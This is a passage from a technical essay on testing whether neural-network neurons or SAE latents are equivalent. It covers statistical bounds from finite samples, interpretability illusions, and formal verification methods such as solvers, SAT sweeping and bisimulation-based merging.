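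More recent work tries to automate the grouping. In *LLMs can annotate attribution graphs*, a language model reads the latents' descriptions and sorts them into supernodes. By automated measures, these groups were as interpretable as groups made by people, and the method found a group for the intermediate step in 97 of 100 two-step questions about capitals. But descriptions can be too coarse to tell latents apart, as with McCann's 101 features labelled "plural nouns". A LessWrong post, *automated circuit interpretation via probe prompting*, instead groups features by how they behave across a set of test prompts, which can separate two with the same description if the prompts include a case where they differ.

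## What agreement on a finite sample establishes

Statistics can partly justify the step from agreement on a sample to agreement on other inputs. It can't show that two units always agree, but it can show that they rarely disagree, provided that three premises hold:

1. The sample inputs are independent draws from a stated distribution.
2. The researcher chose the two units, and decided what counts as a disagreement, before drawing the sample.
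3. The units did not disagree on any of the n inputs.

### One pair of units

Let p be the pair's disagreement rate, the probability that the two units behave differently on a new input from the same distribution. Each input has a probability of 1 − p of showing no disagreement, so the probability that n independent inputs show none is

(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ e^(−pn).

The right-hand side equals 5% when pn = ln 20, which is about 3. A pair with a disagreement rate above 3/n would therefore agree on all n inputs at most 5% of the time. If a pair does agree on all n inputs, we can say with 95% confidence that its disagreement rate is at most about 3/n.

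Suppose x in the running example is equally likely to be anywhere between −10 and 10. The neurons a = ReLU(x) and c = ReLU(x − 1) have different on/off states only when x is greater than 0 and at most 1, so their disagreement rate is 0.05. Four random inputs fail to reveal the difference 81% of the time (0.95⁴), and 100 inputs fail 0.6% of the time. For very small samples 3/n is too rough, and the exact 95% upper bound on the disagreement rate is 1 − 0.05^(1/n). With four inputs this is 53%, so two neurons that match on all four could still disagree on about half of all inputs.

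Comparing activations would reveal the difference with fewer inputs. The activations of a and c differ whenever x is positive, which is half the time, so a sample of four inputs would show no difference only 6% of the time. The bound holds for any definition of disagreement, including "the activations differ by more than 0.1", as long as the researcher chooses it in advance. To test whether one unit is a multiple of another, a researcher can estimate the factor on some inputs and then look for disagreements on new ones.

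The bound never reaches zero. Neuron a and neuron b = ReLU(2x) have the same on/off state on every input, but a sample of a million can only show that they disagree on at most about three inputs in a million. We know from their formulas that the true rate is zero. The bound also limits only how often two units disagree, not by how much. If two units differ by 1,000 on one input in 10,000, their average difference is 0.1, which may matter a great deal after merging.

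### Every pair in a layer

Researchers usually search a whole layer for matching pairs, and some pairs will match by chance. A layer of 2,048 neurons has 2,096,128 pairs. If every pair had a disagreement rate of 0.05, about 12,400 of them would still match on all of 100 random inputs. For each of these pairs, the 3/n upper bound would be 0.03, which is below the true rate.

The union bound corrects for this. The probability that at least one of K pairs misleads us is at most the sum of the K separate probabilities. To keep the total below δ, we allow each pair a probability of δ/K, which gives

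p ≤ ln(K/δ)/n

for every pair that shows no disagreement. With K = 2,096,128 and δ = 0.05, this is about 17.6/n. Searching two million pairs instead of testing one therefore takes only about six times as many inputs. Because the bound covers all the pairs at once, the researcher can look at the sample first and then pick out the pairs that match.

Yan, Oikarinen and Weng (2025), in *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability*, use the same argument for the related problem of matching a neuron to the best description on a fixed list. Their theorem also requires independent inputs, and it guarantees that the description chosen on the sample is nearly as good as the best one on the list. The theorem applies to pairs of neurons if a second neuron replaces the description.

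### The estimate of two million inputs

Kutomanov estimates that a layer of 2,048 neurons, each with 512 incoming weights, needs a sample of 2,054,825 inputs. The aim is to measure how often each neuron is active to within 0.05, with at most a 1% chance that any of the measurements is further off. The estimate solves

n ≥ (1/0.05²) · [513·ln(2en/513) + ln(2·2,048/0.01)].

The number 513 is a Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension, the largest number of points that a family of yes/no rules can label in every possible way. Each ReLU neuron divides its inputs with a flat boundary, and the family of all such divisions in 512 dimensions has a VC dimension of 513. But a neuron with fixed weights is a single rule, which can label a set of points in only one way, so its VC dimension is 0. Kutomanov assigns 513 to each neuron and then adds a union bound over the 2,048 neurons. The union bound is unnecessary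 because the VC term already covers every possible neuron.

For neurons fixed in advance, we can use Hoeffding's inequality, a standard limit on how far an observed frequency is likely to be from the true one. Together with the union bound, it requires

n ≥ ln(2·2,048/0.01) / (2·0.05²) ≈ 2,585.

Kutomanov's estimate is about 800 times larger. The table compares the number of inputs needed for different goals, all with a tolerance of 0.05 and a 1% chance of failure.

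| Goal | Inputs needed |
|---|---|
| Bound the disagreement rate of every pair that never disagrees | 384 |
| Measure every neuron's firing frequency | 2,585 |
| Measure every pair's disagreement rate | 3,971 |
| Bound the rate of every pair that never disagrees, for neurons that may depend on the sample | about 509,000 |
| Measure every firing frequency, for neurons that may depend on the sample | 2,054,825 (Kutomanov) |

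The first row needs the fewest inputs because seeing no disagreements is strong evidence. Halving the tolerance doubles the number of inputs in that row but quadruples it in the next two.

The last two rows apply when the neurons were not fixed before the researcher drew the sample, most obviously when the network was trained on it. Training could then have adjusted the weights to these particular inputs, so the bound has to cover every set of weights that training might have produced. (The figure of 509,000 comes from a standard VC bound applied to all possible pairs of neurons.)

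Kutomanov's own experiment falls into this category. Kutomanov trained both ellipse networks on 80% of the 16,000 points, then compared their neurons on all 16,000. The remaining 3,200 points would have been enough for the comparison, since measuring the firing frequencies of 64 fixed neurons takes about 1,900. The formula above also assumes independent draws, but Kutomanov spread the points evenly along both axes, which often makes estimates more accurate.

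Even accurate firing frequencies would not show that two neurons agree. Neurons a and d = ReLU(−x) are each active on half of the inputs between −10 and 10, but never together. Kutomanov acknowledges that the estimate guarantees only the individual frequencies, not how the neurons' active regions overlap.

Agreement on two million inputs is still strong evidence that two neurons rarely disagree. If the neurons were fixed before the sample was drawn, we can be 99% confident that every pair in the layer that never disagrees on the sample has a disagreement rate below about one in 107,000. This is a much stronger result than agreement within a tolerance of 0.05. Two neurons that are each active on 2% of inputs, with no overlap, would meet that tolerance because they disagree on only 4% of inputs.

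### Units that are rarely active

Suppose two units are each active on one input in 100,000, but never on the same one. They disagree on 2 inputs in 100,000, so a sample of 10,000 inputs has an 82% chance of containing no disagreement. The bound of 3/10,000 on their disagreement rate is correct, but we can't infer from it whether the units have anything in common, because both are almost always off.

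Yan and colleagues show how misleading this kind of agreement can be by simulating a neuron that is active on 5% of inputs and a concept that is present in 0.1% of them. The two match on 95.08% of inputs, but they occur together on only 1.8% of the inputs where either occurs. A concept that never occurred would match the neuron on 95% of inputs. Overall match was also the quickest of the five measures to estimate accurately, so a researcher could get a precise estimate without learning much about whether the neuron corresponds to the concept.

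The solution is to count only the inputs on which at least one unit is active, as the Jaccard index does. Let q be the probability that the units disagree on such an input, which for on/off states is the Jaccard distance over the whole distribution. If the units agree on all m such inputs in the sample, the same argument as before shows that q is at most about 3/m with 95% confidence.

| Inputs with at least one unit active (m) | 95% bound on q if the units always agree |
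|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 3 | 63% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 10% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 300 | 1% |

In the example of two units that are each active once in 100,000 inputs, reaching m = 300 would take at least 15 million inputs, or 30 million if the units are always active together. Searching every pair in a layer of 2,048 neurons also requires the union bound, which raises the limit for m = 100 from 3% to 16%. For units that are almost always active, the researcher should instead count the inputs on which at least one is off.

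Yan and colleagues make the same adjustment when measuring the overlap between a neuron and a concept. They replace the sample size with the number of inputs on which the neuron is active or the concept is present, and suggest collecting data until that number is large enough.

### Units that look dead

If neither unit is ever active, m is 0 and the sample contains no evidence about whether they agree when active. This is common. In *Neurons in Large Language Models*, Voita, Ferrando and Nalmpantis (2024) recorded the activity of MLP neurons in the OPT family of language models, which use ReLU, on more than 20 million tokens of encyclopedia articles, legal texts, code, mathematics and other material. In some layers of the largest model, which has 66 billion parameters, more than 70% of the neurons were never active. All the layers with many such "dead" neurons were in the first half of the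 network.

Voita and colleagues point out that these neurons may be unable to activate, or may respond to patterns too rare to appear in their data. If the tokens were independent, finding no activations in 20 million of them would put an upper limit of about one in seven million on a single neuron's firing rate. A neuron firing at that rate would still activate about 150,000 times in a trillion tokens.

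Some of their other findings make rare triggers plausible. The largest model has 5,351 neurons that detect particular tokens, each responding almost only to a group of one to five tokens, often variants of one word. Such a neuron would look dead on a sample without its tokens. They also found neurons that are active only at the first few positions in a text, and these would look dead on a sample taken only from the middle of documents.

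More recent results suggest that much of this inactivity persists across different kinds of text. In *Aurora*, Dewulf, Pai and colleagues (2026) tested Rnj-1, a language model with 8.3 billion parameters, on two datasets of web text, one of code and one of mathematics. About 5,630 of its 524,288 neurons were dead on each dataset, and at least 99.8% of these were dead on all four. In the first layer of another model, Laguna-XS.2, about 28% of neurons were dead on every dataset. They attribute the dead neurons to Muon, the algorithm used to train both models, which can keep giving some neurons very small updates.

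However, Dewulf and colleagues use "dead" in a different sense, for a neuron whose learning signal is very weak and whose root-mean-square activation is below 5% of the layer's median. A neuron active on only one token in a million has a root-mean-square activation a thousand times smaller than its activation on that token, so it could easily meet the second condition. Their result is good evidence that these neurons contribute little on typical text in any of the four datasets, but it doesn't rule out rare triggers. They describe this part of their study as preliminary.

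The number of dead neurons also depends on the activation function. *Interpreting the Effects of Quantization on LLMs* (2025) reports few dead neurons in Llama, Qwen and Mistral models and suggests that SiLU is the reason. With SiLU, a neuron can contribute very little without counting as dead under a strict definition.

The share of SAE latents that are dead depends heavily on the type of model. *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports SAEs with no dead latents for every language model tested, while for many protein and vision models even the best settings left most latents dead. *Feature Starvation as Geometric Instability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) measures how many latents that are inactive over one stretch of 10 to 50 million training tokens become active in the next. It warns that counts of dead latents from a single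 batch are noisy because latents for rare concepts often look dead. The same check would be useful after training, because a latent that becomes active then must be responding to new inputs, whereas during training the cause may also be a change in the weights.

### Tokens from the same document

Everything so far assumes independent inputs, but language-model samples usually contain many tokens from each document, and these tokens are related. A document about chess, for example, contains many chess terms. *Sparser, Faster, Lighter Transformer Language Models* notes that tokens in the same text tend to activate similar sets of neurons, and uses this similarity to speed up computation.

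Suppose two neurons disagree on every token of the 1% of documents that are about chess and agree on all other tokens. A researcher samples 100 documents of 1,000 tokens each. There is a 37% chance (0.99¹⁰⁰) that none is about chess, in which case the neurons agree on all 100,000 tokens. A researcher who then treated the tokens as independent would bound the disagreement rate at 0.003%, when the true rate is 1%.

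A safe approach is to count documents instead of tokens. If D independent documents contain no disagreements, then with 95% confidence at most about 3/D of all documents contain one. For documents of equal length, the disagreement rate per token can't exceed this fraction. With 100 documents the bound is 3%, which is correct in the chess example. The same applies to rarely active units. If a unit responds to one person's name and a single article repeats that name 300 times, then m = 300 but only one document provides evidence.

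The usual way to handle grouped data is to resample whole groups, as Suvorikova and colleagues do with documents when comparing SAE latents. This can matter even when the groups are small. *What Proves You Wrong* (2026) compares language models using sets of six related comparisons, and resampling whole sets made the confidence intervals 11% to 27% wider than resampling individual comparisons. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) resamples the groups first and then the cases within each one.

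Documents can widen intervals much more because they contain many more tokens. If each group has k members and any two members correlate at ρ, the variance of an average is 1 + (k − 1)ρ times what it would be with independent members. An interval 11% wider with k = 6 corresponds to ρ of about 0.05. With the same weak correlation and 1,000 tokens per document, intervals would be about seven times as wide as with independent tokens, and 100,000 tokens would give about the same precision as 2,000 independent ones.

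However, resampling fails when the sample contains no disagreements, which is the case that matters most for grouping. Every resample then also contains none, so the interval for the disagreement rate has zero width. A researcher whose units agree on the whole sample needs the 3/D bound instead.

### Reusing the sample

The second premise fails when researchers use the same sample to form groups and to check them. Units grouped for having equal signatures on a sample will have equal signatures when checked on it, so the check adds nothing. *An LLM-Associated Register Shift in Korean Journal Abstracts* (2026), which looks for words that became more common after language models arrived, faces a similar problem. It selects words and calculates their confidence intervals from the same abstracts, and cautions that these intervals don't have their nominal 95% coverage. For one result, it avoids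 the problem by choosing the words on half of the journals and testing them on the other half.

Splitting the sample can give a tighter bound than applying a union bound over all pairs of neurons. Suppose a researcher uses half of n inputs to find 50 candidate pairs among 2,048 neurons, then tests only those pairs on the other half. With 95% confidence, the pairs that pass have a disagreement rate of at most ln(50/0.05)/(n/2), or about 13.8/n, compared with 17.6/n for testing all pairs on the full sample. The advantage disappears if the first half leaves too many candidates, and the bound holds only if the researcher doesn't adjust the candidates after seeing the second half.

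A researcher can check for disagreements while adding inputs and stop at any point before the first one, and the bound of 3/n still holds. The bound fails only if a pair of units with disagreement rate p agrees on all of the first 3/p or so inputs, which happens at most 5% of the time regardless of when the researcher stops. But discarding an input because the units disagreed on it, perhaps as an outlier, makes the bound invalid.

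### Inputs from a different distribution

Even with independent inputs and a fresh sample, the bound holds only for the distribution the sample came from. Neurons a and c disagree on 5% of inputs between −10 and 10, but if the network later receives only inputs between 0 and 2, the neurons will disagree on half of them. If no input is more than R times as likely in use as it was in sampling, the disagreement rate can grow by at most a factor of R, which is 10 in this example. If the network receives inputs that the sampling could never have produced, the sample doesn't limit how often the neurons disagree. For example, ReLU(x₁) and ReLU(x₂) always agree when sampled only where x₁ = x₂, but they can disagree on other inputs.

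Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) gave the classic demonstration in language models in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*. They ran BERT on 624,712 sentences from four sources and looked at the ten sentences that most strongly activated each neuron in a random sample. (Like Dalvi and colleagues, they use "neuron" for a coordinate of a layer's output.) On questions from Quora, the top sentences for neuron 221 were about the meanings of songs. On Wikipedia passages used for question answering, they described events on particular dates, and in novels they described people taking objects out of bags and pockets.

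Other neurons behaved similarly, averaging 2.5 distinct patterns each across the four sources. The annotators weren't simply imagining the patterns, since both saw a pattern in 20 of 25 sets of top sentences, compared with 4 of 29 sets of random sentences. But they also saw a pattern in 27 of 33 sets for random directions in the activation space, so a clear pattern isn't evidence that a neuron has a special role.

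Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute the illusion partly to each source occupying its own region of BERT's activation space, where neighbouring sentences have similar meanings. The most strongly activating sentences from one source therefore tend to resemble each other, whatever the neuron does elsewhere. However, for 1.9% of word–neuron pairs, the word's frequency rose or fell steadily with the neuron's activation in all four sources. This share is small but far larger than chance would produce. Within a single source, the share was 23% to 30%.

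Their data also show why two neurons with the same top examples may not be alike. One Quora question about a line in a song was among the top ten sentences for 56 of the 768 neurons. The 1% of Quora sentences furthest from the rest accounted for 48% of all top-ten places. Unusual sentences strongly activate many neurons, so a researcher who compared only top examples would find matches that are due more to the sentences than to similarity between the neurons.

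Later studies found the same problem in image models. *Overlooked factors in concept-based explanations* (2022) labelled the same neurons using two collections of images. One neuron was labelled "pool table" with the first collection and "airplane" with the second, and another changed from "bookcase" to "bus". Some neurons, such as one for beds, kept the same label. The collections also have different label vocabularies, which explains milder changes like "sea" to "water".

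*Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) argues that neurons that predict one particular next word are less vulnerable to the illusion, especially when the examples come from a varied collection of texts, but concedes that it could still occur. Yan and colleagues test whether a neuron's description is stable by resampling the images 100 times. This shows whether the description depends on a few images, but not whether it would hold for a different kind of image, because every resample comes from the same collection.

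Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023) tested replacement, which is closer to merging than the descriptions Bolukbasi and colleagues studied. In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, they trained small transformers to predict closing brackets in sequences with 20 types of bracket, nested up to ten deep. They then simplified the vectors that determine which earlier tokens the model attends to. One method clustered these vectors and replaced each with the centre of its cluster. Another kept only a few dimensions. Both used 1,000 training sequences to find the clusters or dimensions.

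A version with four dimensions made almost exactly the same predictions as the original on new sequences with familiar arrangements of brackets. On unfamiliar arrangements, it often gave different answers, although the original was still nearly always right. Clustering had the same weakness. A researcher who tested only familiar arrangements would have concluded that the discarded detail was unnecessary, but the model needed it to generalise to unfamiliar ones.

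A third simplification erred in the other direction. It makes the model attend only to the token with the highest score, and it doesn't depend on any data. The simplified model matched the original on unfamiliar arrangements but did slightly better on deeper nesting, so someone studying it would have overestimated the original there.

Friedman and colleagues found similar gaps in larger models trained to predict the next character of Java code and tested on JavaScript, PHP and Go. For words that had already appeared in the code, simplifying one attention head reduced agreement with the original model to 75% on Java and to as little as 61% on the other languages. But there was no clear gap on Java code with deeper nesting. The models were still small, and the experiments simplified attention instead of merging neurons, so the figures don't apply to neuron groups. The experiments do show that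 a replacement can be almost perfect on one distribution and poor on another that the original model handles well.

Bolukbasi and colleagues recommend testing interpretations on several datasets. For groups of units, this means calculating a separate bound on disagreement for each kind of input that matters. Suppose two units never disagree on a sample of 40,000 independent inputs, 400 of which are legal texts. Their overall disagreement rate is at most about 0.0075%, but the bound for legal texts is 0.75% because it is based on only 400 inputs.

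Testing several datasets helps only if the researcher thinks of the right ones. Friedman and colleagues give an example from neuroscience, where early studies of the retina used simple stimuli such as bars and grids. Some retinal cells respond only when an object moves differently from its background, so more tests with bars and grids would not have revealed what those cells do.

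## Proving that neurons agree beyond the sample

To prove that two neurons never disagree, we need the network's weights, which determine what each neuron does on untested inputs. Sometimes comparing the two neurons' weights is enough. Otherwise, a program has to search a whole region of inputs for one on which the neurons differ.

### Comparing weights directly

If two non-constant ReLU neurons receive the same inputs, and those inputs can take any values, the neurons are equal on every input exactly when they have the same weights and bias. This is because a neuron computes w·x + β wherever it is active, and two such formulas can agree on half of the input space only if they are identical. To also match neurons that differ only by a positive factor, we normalise them first, as described earlier. The comparison needs no data, and hashing the normalised weights and biases finds every match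 in a layer at once.

Matching weights prove equality in any layer and for any activation function, including the gated neurons of language models. But neurons with different weights can also be equal if their inputs are restricted. For example, ReLU(x₁), ReLU(x₂) and ReLU(3x₁ − 2x₂) are all equal wherever x₁ = x₂.

In *Beyond Structural Symmetries*, Bürgin, Herbst and colleagues (2026) work out when neurons with different weights have the same activations on all inputs in a subspace, such as a line or plane through the origin. Only the projection of a neuron's weights onto the subspace affects its activation there. The weights (1, 0), (0, 1) and (3, −2) all project to (½, ½) on the line x₁ = x₂, so the three neurons have equal activations at every point on it. At the input (1, 0), which is off the line, their activations are 1, 0 and 3.

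The result covers neurons without biases. For ReLU, it also requires the possible inputs to include a set that spans the subspace and contains −x whenever it contains x. A neuron whose weighted sum is s on one input has the sum −s on the opposite input, and the two activations together determine s. Without opposite inputs, weight vectors with different projections onto the subspace can give the same activations. For instance, if x₁ is always positive, ReLU(−x₁) and ReLU(−2x₁) are both always zero.

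Bürgin and colleagues tested whether corresponding neurons in separately trained networks learn similar functions. They fixed some of each neuron's weights at random values, the same in every training run, to distinguish the neurons from one another. They then averaged the weights of two trained networks, which works well only if corresponding neurons compute similar functions. With 64 hidden neurons and data that varied in 32 dimensions, averaging lowered training accuracy by 6.1 percentage points. With two-dimensional data, it lowered accuracy by 46.4 points. This fits the theory, since in two dimensions many neurons can compute nearly the same function despite their different fixed weights. However, each figure comes from only two pairs of networks.

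Real data usually lie near a subspace, not exactly in it. If two neurons have the same bias and the same projection, their activations on an input differ by at most

(length of w − w′) × (distance of the input from the subspace).

For ReLU(x₁) and ReLU(x₂) at the input (1, 1.1), this gives about 1.41 × 0.071 = 0.1, which is the difference between their activations. A guaranteed limit on how far inputs can be from the subspace therefore also limits how much the neurons can differ.

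### Searching for the largest difference

In deeper layers, even the subspace test can miss equal neurons. Suppose a second layer receives a = ReLU(x) and d = ReLU(−x), and has neurons ReLU(a) and ReLU(a − d). When x is positive, d is 0, so both neurons output x. Otherwise, a is 0 and both neurons output 0. They are equal on every input, although their weights differ and the possible values of (a, d) span the whole plane. They are equal because a and d are never active together, which we can see only by checking the cases.

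Programs called solvers check such cases automatically. Given two neurons u and v and a region of inputs, a solver searches for the largest possible value of |u(x) − v(x)|. If the maximum is zero, the neurons are functionally equivalent on that region; otherwise, the solver returns an input on which they differ. To set up the search, we can remove all later layers and add a single output, u − v. *Approximate Bisimulation Relations for Neural Networks* (2022) similarly connects two whole networks with a final layer that computes the difference between their outputs. *VNN-LIB 2.0* (2026), a standard language for describing such problems to solvers, can refer to several networks and to their hidden neurons.

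Once we fix which ReLU neurons are on and which are off, the network is linear, and linear programming quickly finds the largest difference. For a and c = ReLU(x − 1) on inputs from −10 to 10, there are four combinations of states:

| State of a | State of c | Inputs | Largest difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| off | off | x ≤ 0 | 0 |
| on | off | 0 < x ≤ 1 | 1 |
| on | on | x > 1 | 1 |
| off | on | none | – |

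The maximum is therefore 1, and x = 1 is a separating input. With n neurons there are up to 2ⁿ combinations, so each extra neuron can double the computation. Solvers reduce the number by first bounding each neuron's weighted sum over the region. If the sum can't change sign, only one state is possible. For the remaining neurons, a solver can replace ReLU with looser linear limits and split the problem into "on" and "off" cases only if the bound is too weak. This often saves a lot of computation, but the general problem is NP-complete, and no known method is fast on every network.

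A solver can also get tighter bounds on the difference between two neurons by tracking that difference directly instead of subtracting one neuron's range from the other's. If a = x and b = 2x, with x between 0 and 1, then 2a and b both range from 0 to 2. Subtracting the ranges shows only that the difference lies between −2 and 2, while tracking the difference gives 2x − 2x = 0. *Revisiting Differential Verification* (Teuber, Kern and colleagues, 2024) uses this idea to compare a network with a pruned version of itself. On networks that classify particle jets for CERN, its tool had median speedups of more than 300 times over a leading general solver. *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (2026) shows the same advantage on two copies of a small network, where tracking the difference immediately gives a bound of zero. The method may help much less with two neurons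 whose weights are unrelated, because fewer terms in their difference cancel.

### Proofs about neurons in a small network

The most informative experiments on individual neurons used ACAS Xu, a set of 45 networks that advise drones on avoiding collisions. Each network has five inputs and 300 hidden ReLU neurons. In *Simplifying Neural Networks using Formal Verification*, Gokulanathan, Feldsher and colleagues (2019) looked for neurons that are off on every allowed input. They ran each network on 20,000 random inputs and found 1,069 neurons across the set that stayed off on all of them. They then gave a solver up to four hours to check each one.

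| Result | Candidates |
|---|---|
| Proved to stay off | 535 |
| Found an input that activates the neuron | 15 |
| Ran out of time | 519 |

Of the 550 candidates that the solver settled, 535 (97%) were always off. Random testing was therefore a good guide here, although the unsettled half could be different. The solver could search only for activations at or above a small positive threshold, set to 0.01, so the proofs show that the 535 neurons stay below 0.01, not that they are exactly zero.

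Gokulanathan and colleagues suggested extending their tool to merge duplicate neurons but did not try it. The extension would be simple, because u and v are equal exactly when ReLU(u − v) and ReLU(v − u) are both always off. The tool can already check whether a neuron is always off, so adding these two neurons to the network and checking each would show whether u and v are duplicates.

Proofs become much easier on a smaller region. In *Pruning and Slicing Neural Networks using Formal Verification*, Lahav and Katz (2021) looked for neurons in the same networks that are fixed, meaning always on or always off. Over the full range of inputs, they could prove this for only 4.2% of the 300 neurons. They then divided the range of each of the five inputs into eight parts, which gave 32,768 regions. In a random sample of 50 regions, an average of about 70% of neurons were fixed. Bounding calculations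 limited to ten seconds each found most of these neurons. But each proof holds for only one region, and the number of regions grows exponentially with the number of inputs.

The number of neurons that can switch within the region therefore matters more than network size. A solver may handle a large network on a tiny region but fail on a small network over its full range. It failed in this way for 519 candidates in networks of 300 neurons.

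### SAT sweeping

Circuit designers face a similar problem when they look for logic gates that always have the same output. Their standard method, SAT sweeping, combines simulation with proof. A SAT solver determines whether any assignment of zeros and ones satisfies a set of logical conditions, such as "these two gates have different outputs". The method works as follows:

1. Simulate the circuit on random inputs and put gates with identical outputs into candidate classes.
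2. Take a pair from one class, starting near the circuit's inputs, and have the solver look for an input on which the two gates differ.
3. If no such input exists, merge the gates, which also simplifies later proofs.
4. If the solver finds one, simulate the whole circuit on it and split every class whose members now differ.
5. If the solver runs out of time, leave the pair unmerged and go on to the next.

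In *FRAIGs*, Mishchenko, Jiang and colleagues apply this while building a circuit. They simulate about 4,000 random inputs, use a hash table to find earlier gates with the same outputs, and call the solver only to check those matches. Kutomanov groups neurons by on/off signature, which corresponds to the first step, but does not do the proofs that follow.

In *Improvements to Combinational Equivalence Checking* (2006), Mishchenko, Chatterjee and colleagues flip the bits of each separating input one at a time and simulate the circuit on the new inputs, which often separate other pairs too. On circuits where the solver spent most of its time finding separating inputs, this roughly halved the number of such searches.

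We can sweep the running example over inputs from −10 to 10, counting two neurons as matching if they always have the same on/off state. On the sample −2, −1, 2, 3, neurons a, b and c form one class, and d = ReLU(−x) is in a class by itself.

| Search | Result | What happens next |
|---|---|---|
| An x that activates only one of a and b | None, because both need x > 0 | Merge b into a, with its outgoing weight doubled |
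| An x that activates only one of a and c | x = 0.5 | Add 0.5 to the sample and separate c from a |

Two searches settle all six pairs of neurons, because d already differed from the others on the sample. If the class had also contained ReLU(x − 0.7), the input 0.5 would have separated that neuron from a without another search, but not from c, since both output zero at 0.5.

SAT sweeping remains the basis of current circuit checkers, but some pairs are still very hard. *Datapath Combinational Equivalence Checking With Hybrid Sweeping Engines and Parallelization* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from an industrial arithmetic circuit. About a million rounds of random simulation took less than 0.1 seconds and left 113 candidate pairs. Removing repeated structures reduced these to 48. A modern SAT solver failed to settle ten of the 48 within an hour each. Another exact method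 settled those ten in 3 to 132 seconds each but timed out on 16 others, which the SAT solver settled almost instantly. Chen and colleagues therefore choose the method separately for each pair.

In neural networks, the work on ACAS Xu comes closest to this loop. Gokulanathan and colleagues simulated first and then tried to prove what remained, and Lahav and Katz did the same after bounding calculations had settled most of the fixed neurons. *Verify Implementation Equivalence of Large Models* (2026) applies a related idea to much larger models. It runs two implementations of the same model, then uses the recorded values and a set of rules for rewriting calculations to group matching operations into equivalence classes. This can show that two programs compute the same model, but it doesn't look for trained neurons that happen to duplicate each other.

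### Merging neurons without changing a conclusion

DeepAbstract's proofs could fail because it measured differences between neurons only on a sample. A merging rule based on the weights avoids this problem. *An Abstraction-Based Framework for Neural Network Verification* (Elboher, Gottschlich and Katz, 2019) gives such a rule for proving that a network's output never exceeds some limit. The merged network may be inaccurate, but its output is never lower than the original's, so if it stays within the limit, the original does too.

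They first split each neuron into up to four copies, so that all of a copy's outgoing weights have the same sign and raising its activation either always raises the output or always lowers it. They then merge copies of the same type. For copies that raise the output, the merged neuron gets the larger of each pair of incoming weights and the sum of the outgoing weights. For copies that lower it, the merged neuron also gets the sum of the outgoing weights, but the smaller of each pair of incoming weights. Biases count as weights on a constant input of 1.

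For example, suppose we want to prove that 3a + 4c + 5e never exceeds 30 when x is at most 3, where e = ReLU(x − 2). The three neurons all have incoming weight 1, and their biases are 0, −1 and −2. The merged neuron takes the largest bias, so the readout becomes 12a, which reaches 36 at x = 3. The original readout is only 22 there, so the violation is spurious.

We next refine the merged network by splitting a neuron off again. Elboher and colleagues choose the neuron whose weights and activation differ most from those of the merged neuron. Here, that neuron is e. The new readout, 7a + 5e, is at most 26, which proves the limit of 30 with two neurons instead of three. If a false violation remained, we would split again, in the worst case until we had restored the original network.

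The rule requires the inputs to the merged neurons to be non-negative. ReLU activations always are, but a network's inputs may not be. For example, the rule turns the readout a + d into 2a, which is 0 at x = −1, while the original is 1. The fix is to shift the inputs so that their lowest allowed value is zero and adjust the biases to match.

Elboher and colleagues' method solved 58 of 90 ACAS Xu problems within 20 hours each, compared with 35 for the same solver without merging. On 900 problems about small changes to the input, the method was usually much faster but solved 805, compared with 893 without merging. The merged neurons need not resemble each other, and merging as far as possible leaves at most four per layer. A successful proof therefore shows only that the differences between the merged neurons don't matter for one particular limit, which is much weaker than showing that the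 neurons are the same.

Prabhakar (2021), in *Bisimulations for Neural Network Reduction*, gives a rule that preserves the output exactly. A bisimulation is a way of dividing every layer into groups so that neurons in the same group have:

- the same activation function;
- the same bias;
- the same total incoming weight from each group in the previous layer.

Two neurons in the same group can receive different individual weights from an earlier group, as long as the weights from that group have the same total. In Prabhakar's example, one neuron receives weights 1 and 3 from a group of two, and another receives 2 and 2. If both members of the earlier group have activation z, each neuron receives 4z from them. Applying this argument layer by layer, starting with each input in its own group, proves that neurons in the same group are equal on every input.

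Prabhakar's algorithm starts with large groups and splits them until all the totals match, which gives the smallest network the rule allows. It needs no solver, and checking a proposed grouping takes time proportional to the number of weights. But the rule can fail to group equal neurons. It would separate ReLU(a) from ReLU(a − d), because their incoming weights from d are 0 and −1. It also separates a from b unless we normalise the neurons first.

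Prabhakar expects exact matches to be too rare in many networks for much reduction, and so also allows biases and totals to differ by up to δ. The groups are then no longer unique. For example, if three neurons have incoming weights 0.8, 1.0 and 1.2 and δ is 0.2, we can merge the middle one with either neighbour but not with both. The bound on the error also grows quickly with depth. For ReLU networks, each layer can multiply it by twice the number of neurons in the widest layer times the largest weight. With 300 neurons per layer and a largest weight of 0.1, that is a factor of 60 per layer. The weight-based method that Chau and colleagues found less accurate than merging by activations implements this approximate rule.

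### Looking for separating inputs in language models

None of these methods can yet prove that two neurons in a large language model agree on all text, unless their weights already match. Llama 3.1 8B has about 1,500 times as many MLP neurons as an ACAS Xu network. Its neurons are also gated and use a smooth activation function, while Lahav and Katz's method handles only piecewise-linear ones. A proof would also have to cover attention and normalisation. Prabhakar's rule allows many activation functions, but it applies to simple layered networks and requires matching weights.

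Checking every possible text works only on very small domains. Llama 3.1 has a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, so a researcher could run every one-token text and prove that two neurons agree on all of them. But there are about 2 × 10¹⁵ three-token texts.

Searching for an input that separates two neurons is much more practical, because a single one disproves equality. For example, a and ReLU(x − 0.001) have different on/off states only when 0 < x ≤ 0.001. A random search between −10 and 10 needs about 60,000 inputs for a 95% chance of finding a difference. A targeted search can start with the interval from x = −1, where both neurons are off, to x = 3, where both are on. It tests the midpoint and, if the neurons' states still match there, keeps the half with both neurons off at one end and both on at the other. This finds a separating input in at most 12 steps.

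There is no midpoint between two texts, but a researcher could start from a passage that activates both neurons and change one word at a time until neither is active. If one neuron switches off before the other, the passages between those steps separate the two, because they activate only one of them. The researcher could also look for texts that strongly activate one neuron and check the other, or use gradients to suggest which words to change. As in circuit design, the researcher can add each separating text to the sample, where it may also split other groups of neurons.

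A search for an input on which two neurons disagree may find text that nobody would write. Such text would still disprove equality on all possible text, but the neurons might be interchangeable on ordinary text. A failed search doesn't prove that the neurons are equal, and its inputs can't count towards the statistical bound of 3/n because they are not random draws. It therefore makes sense to search first, split the groups using any disagreements found, and then draw a fresh random sample to bound how often the remaining pairs disagree.
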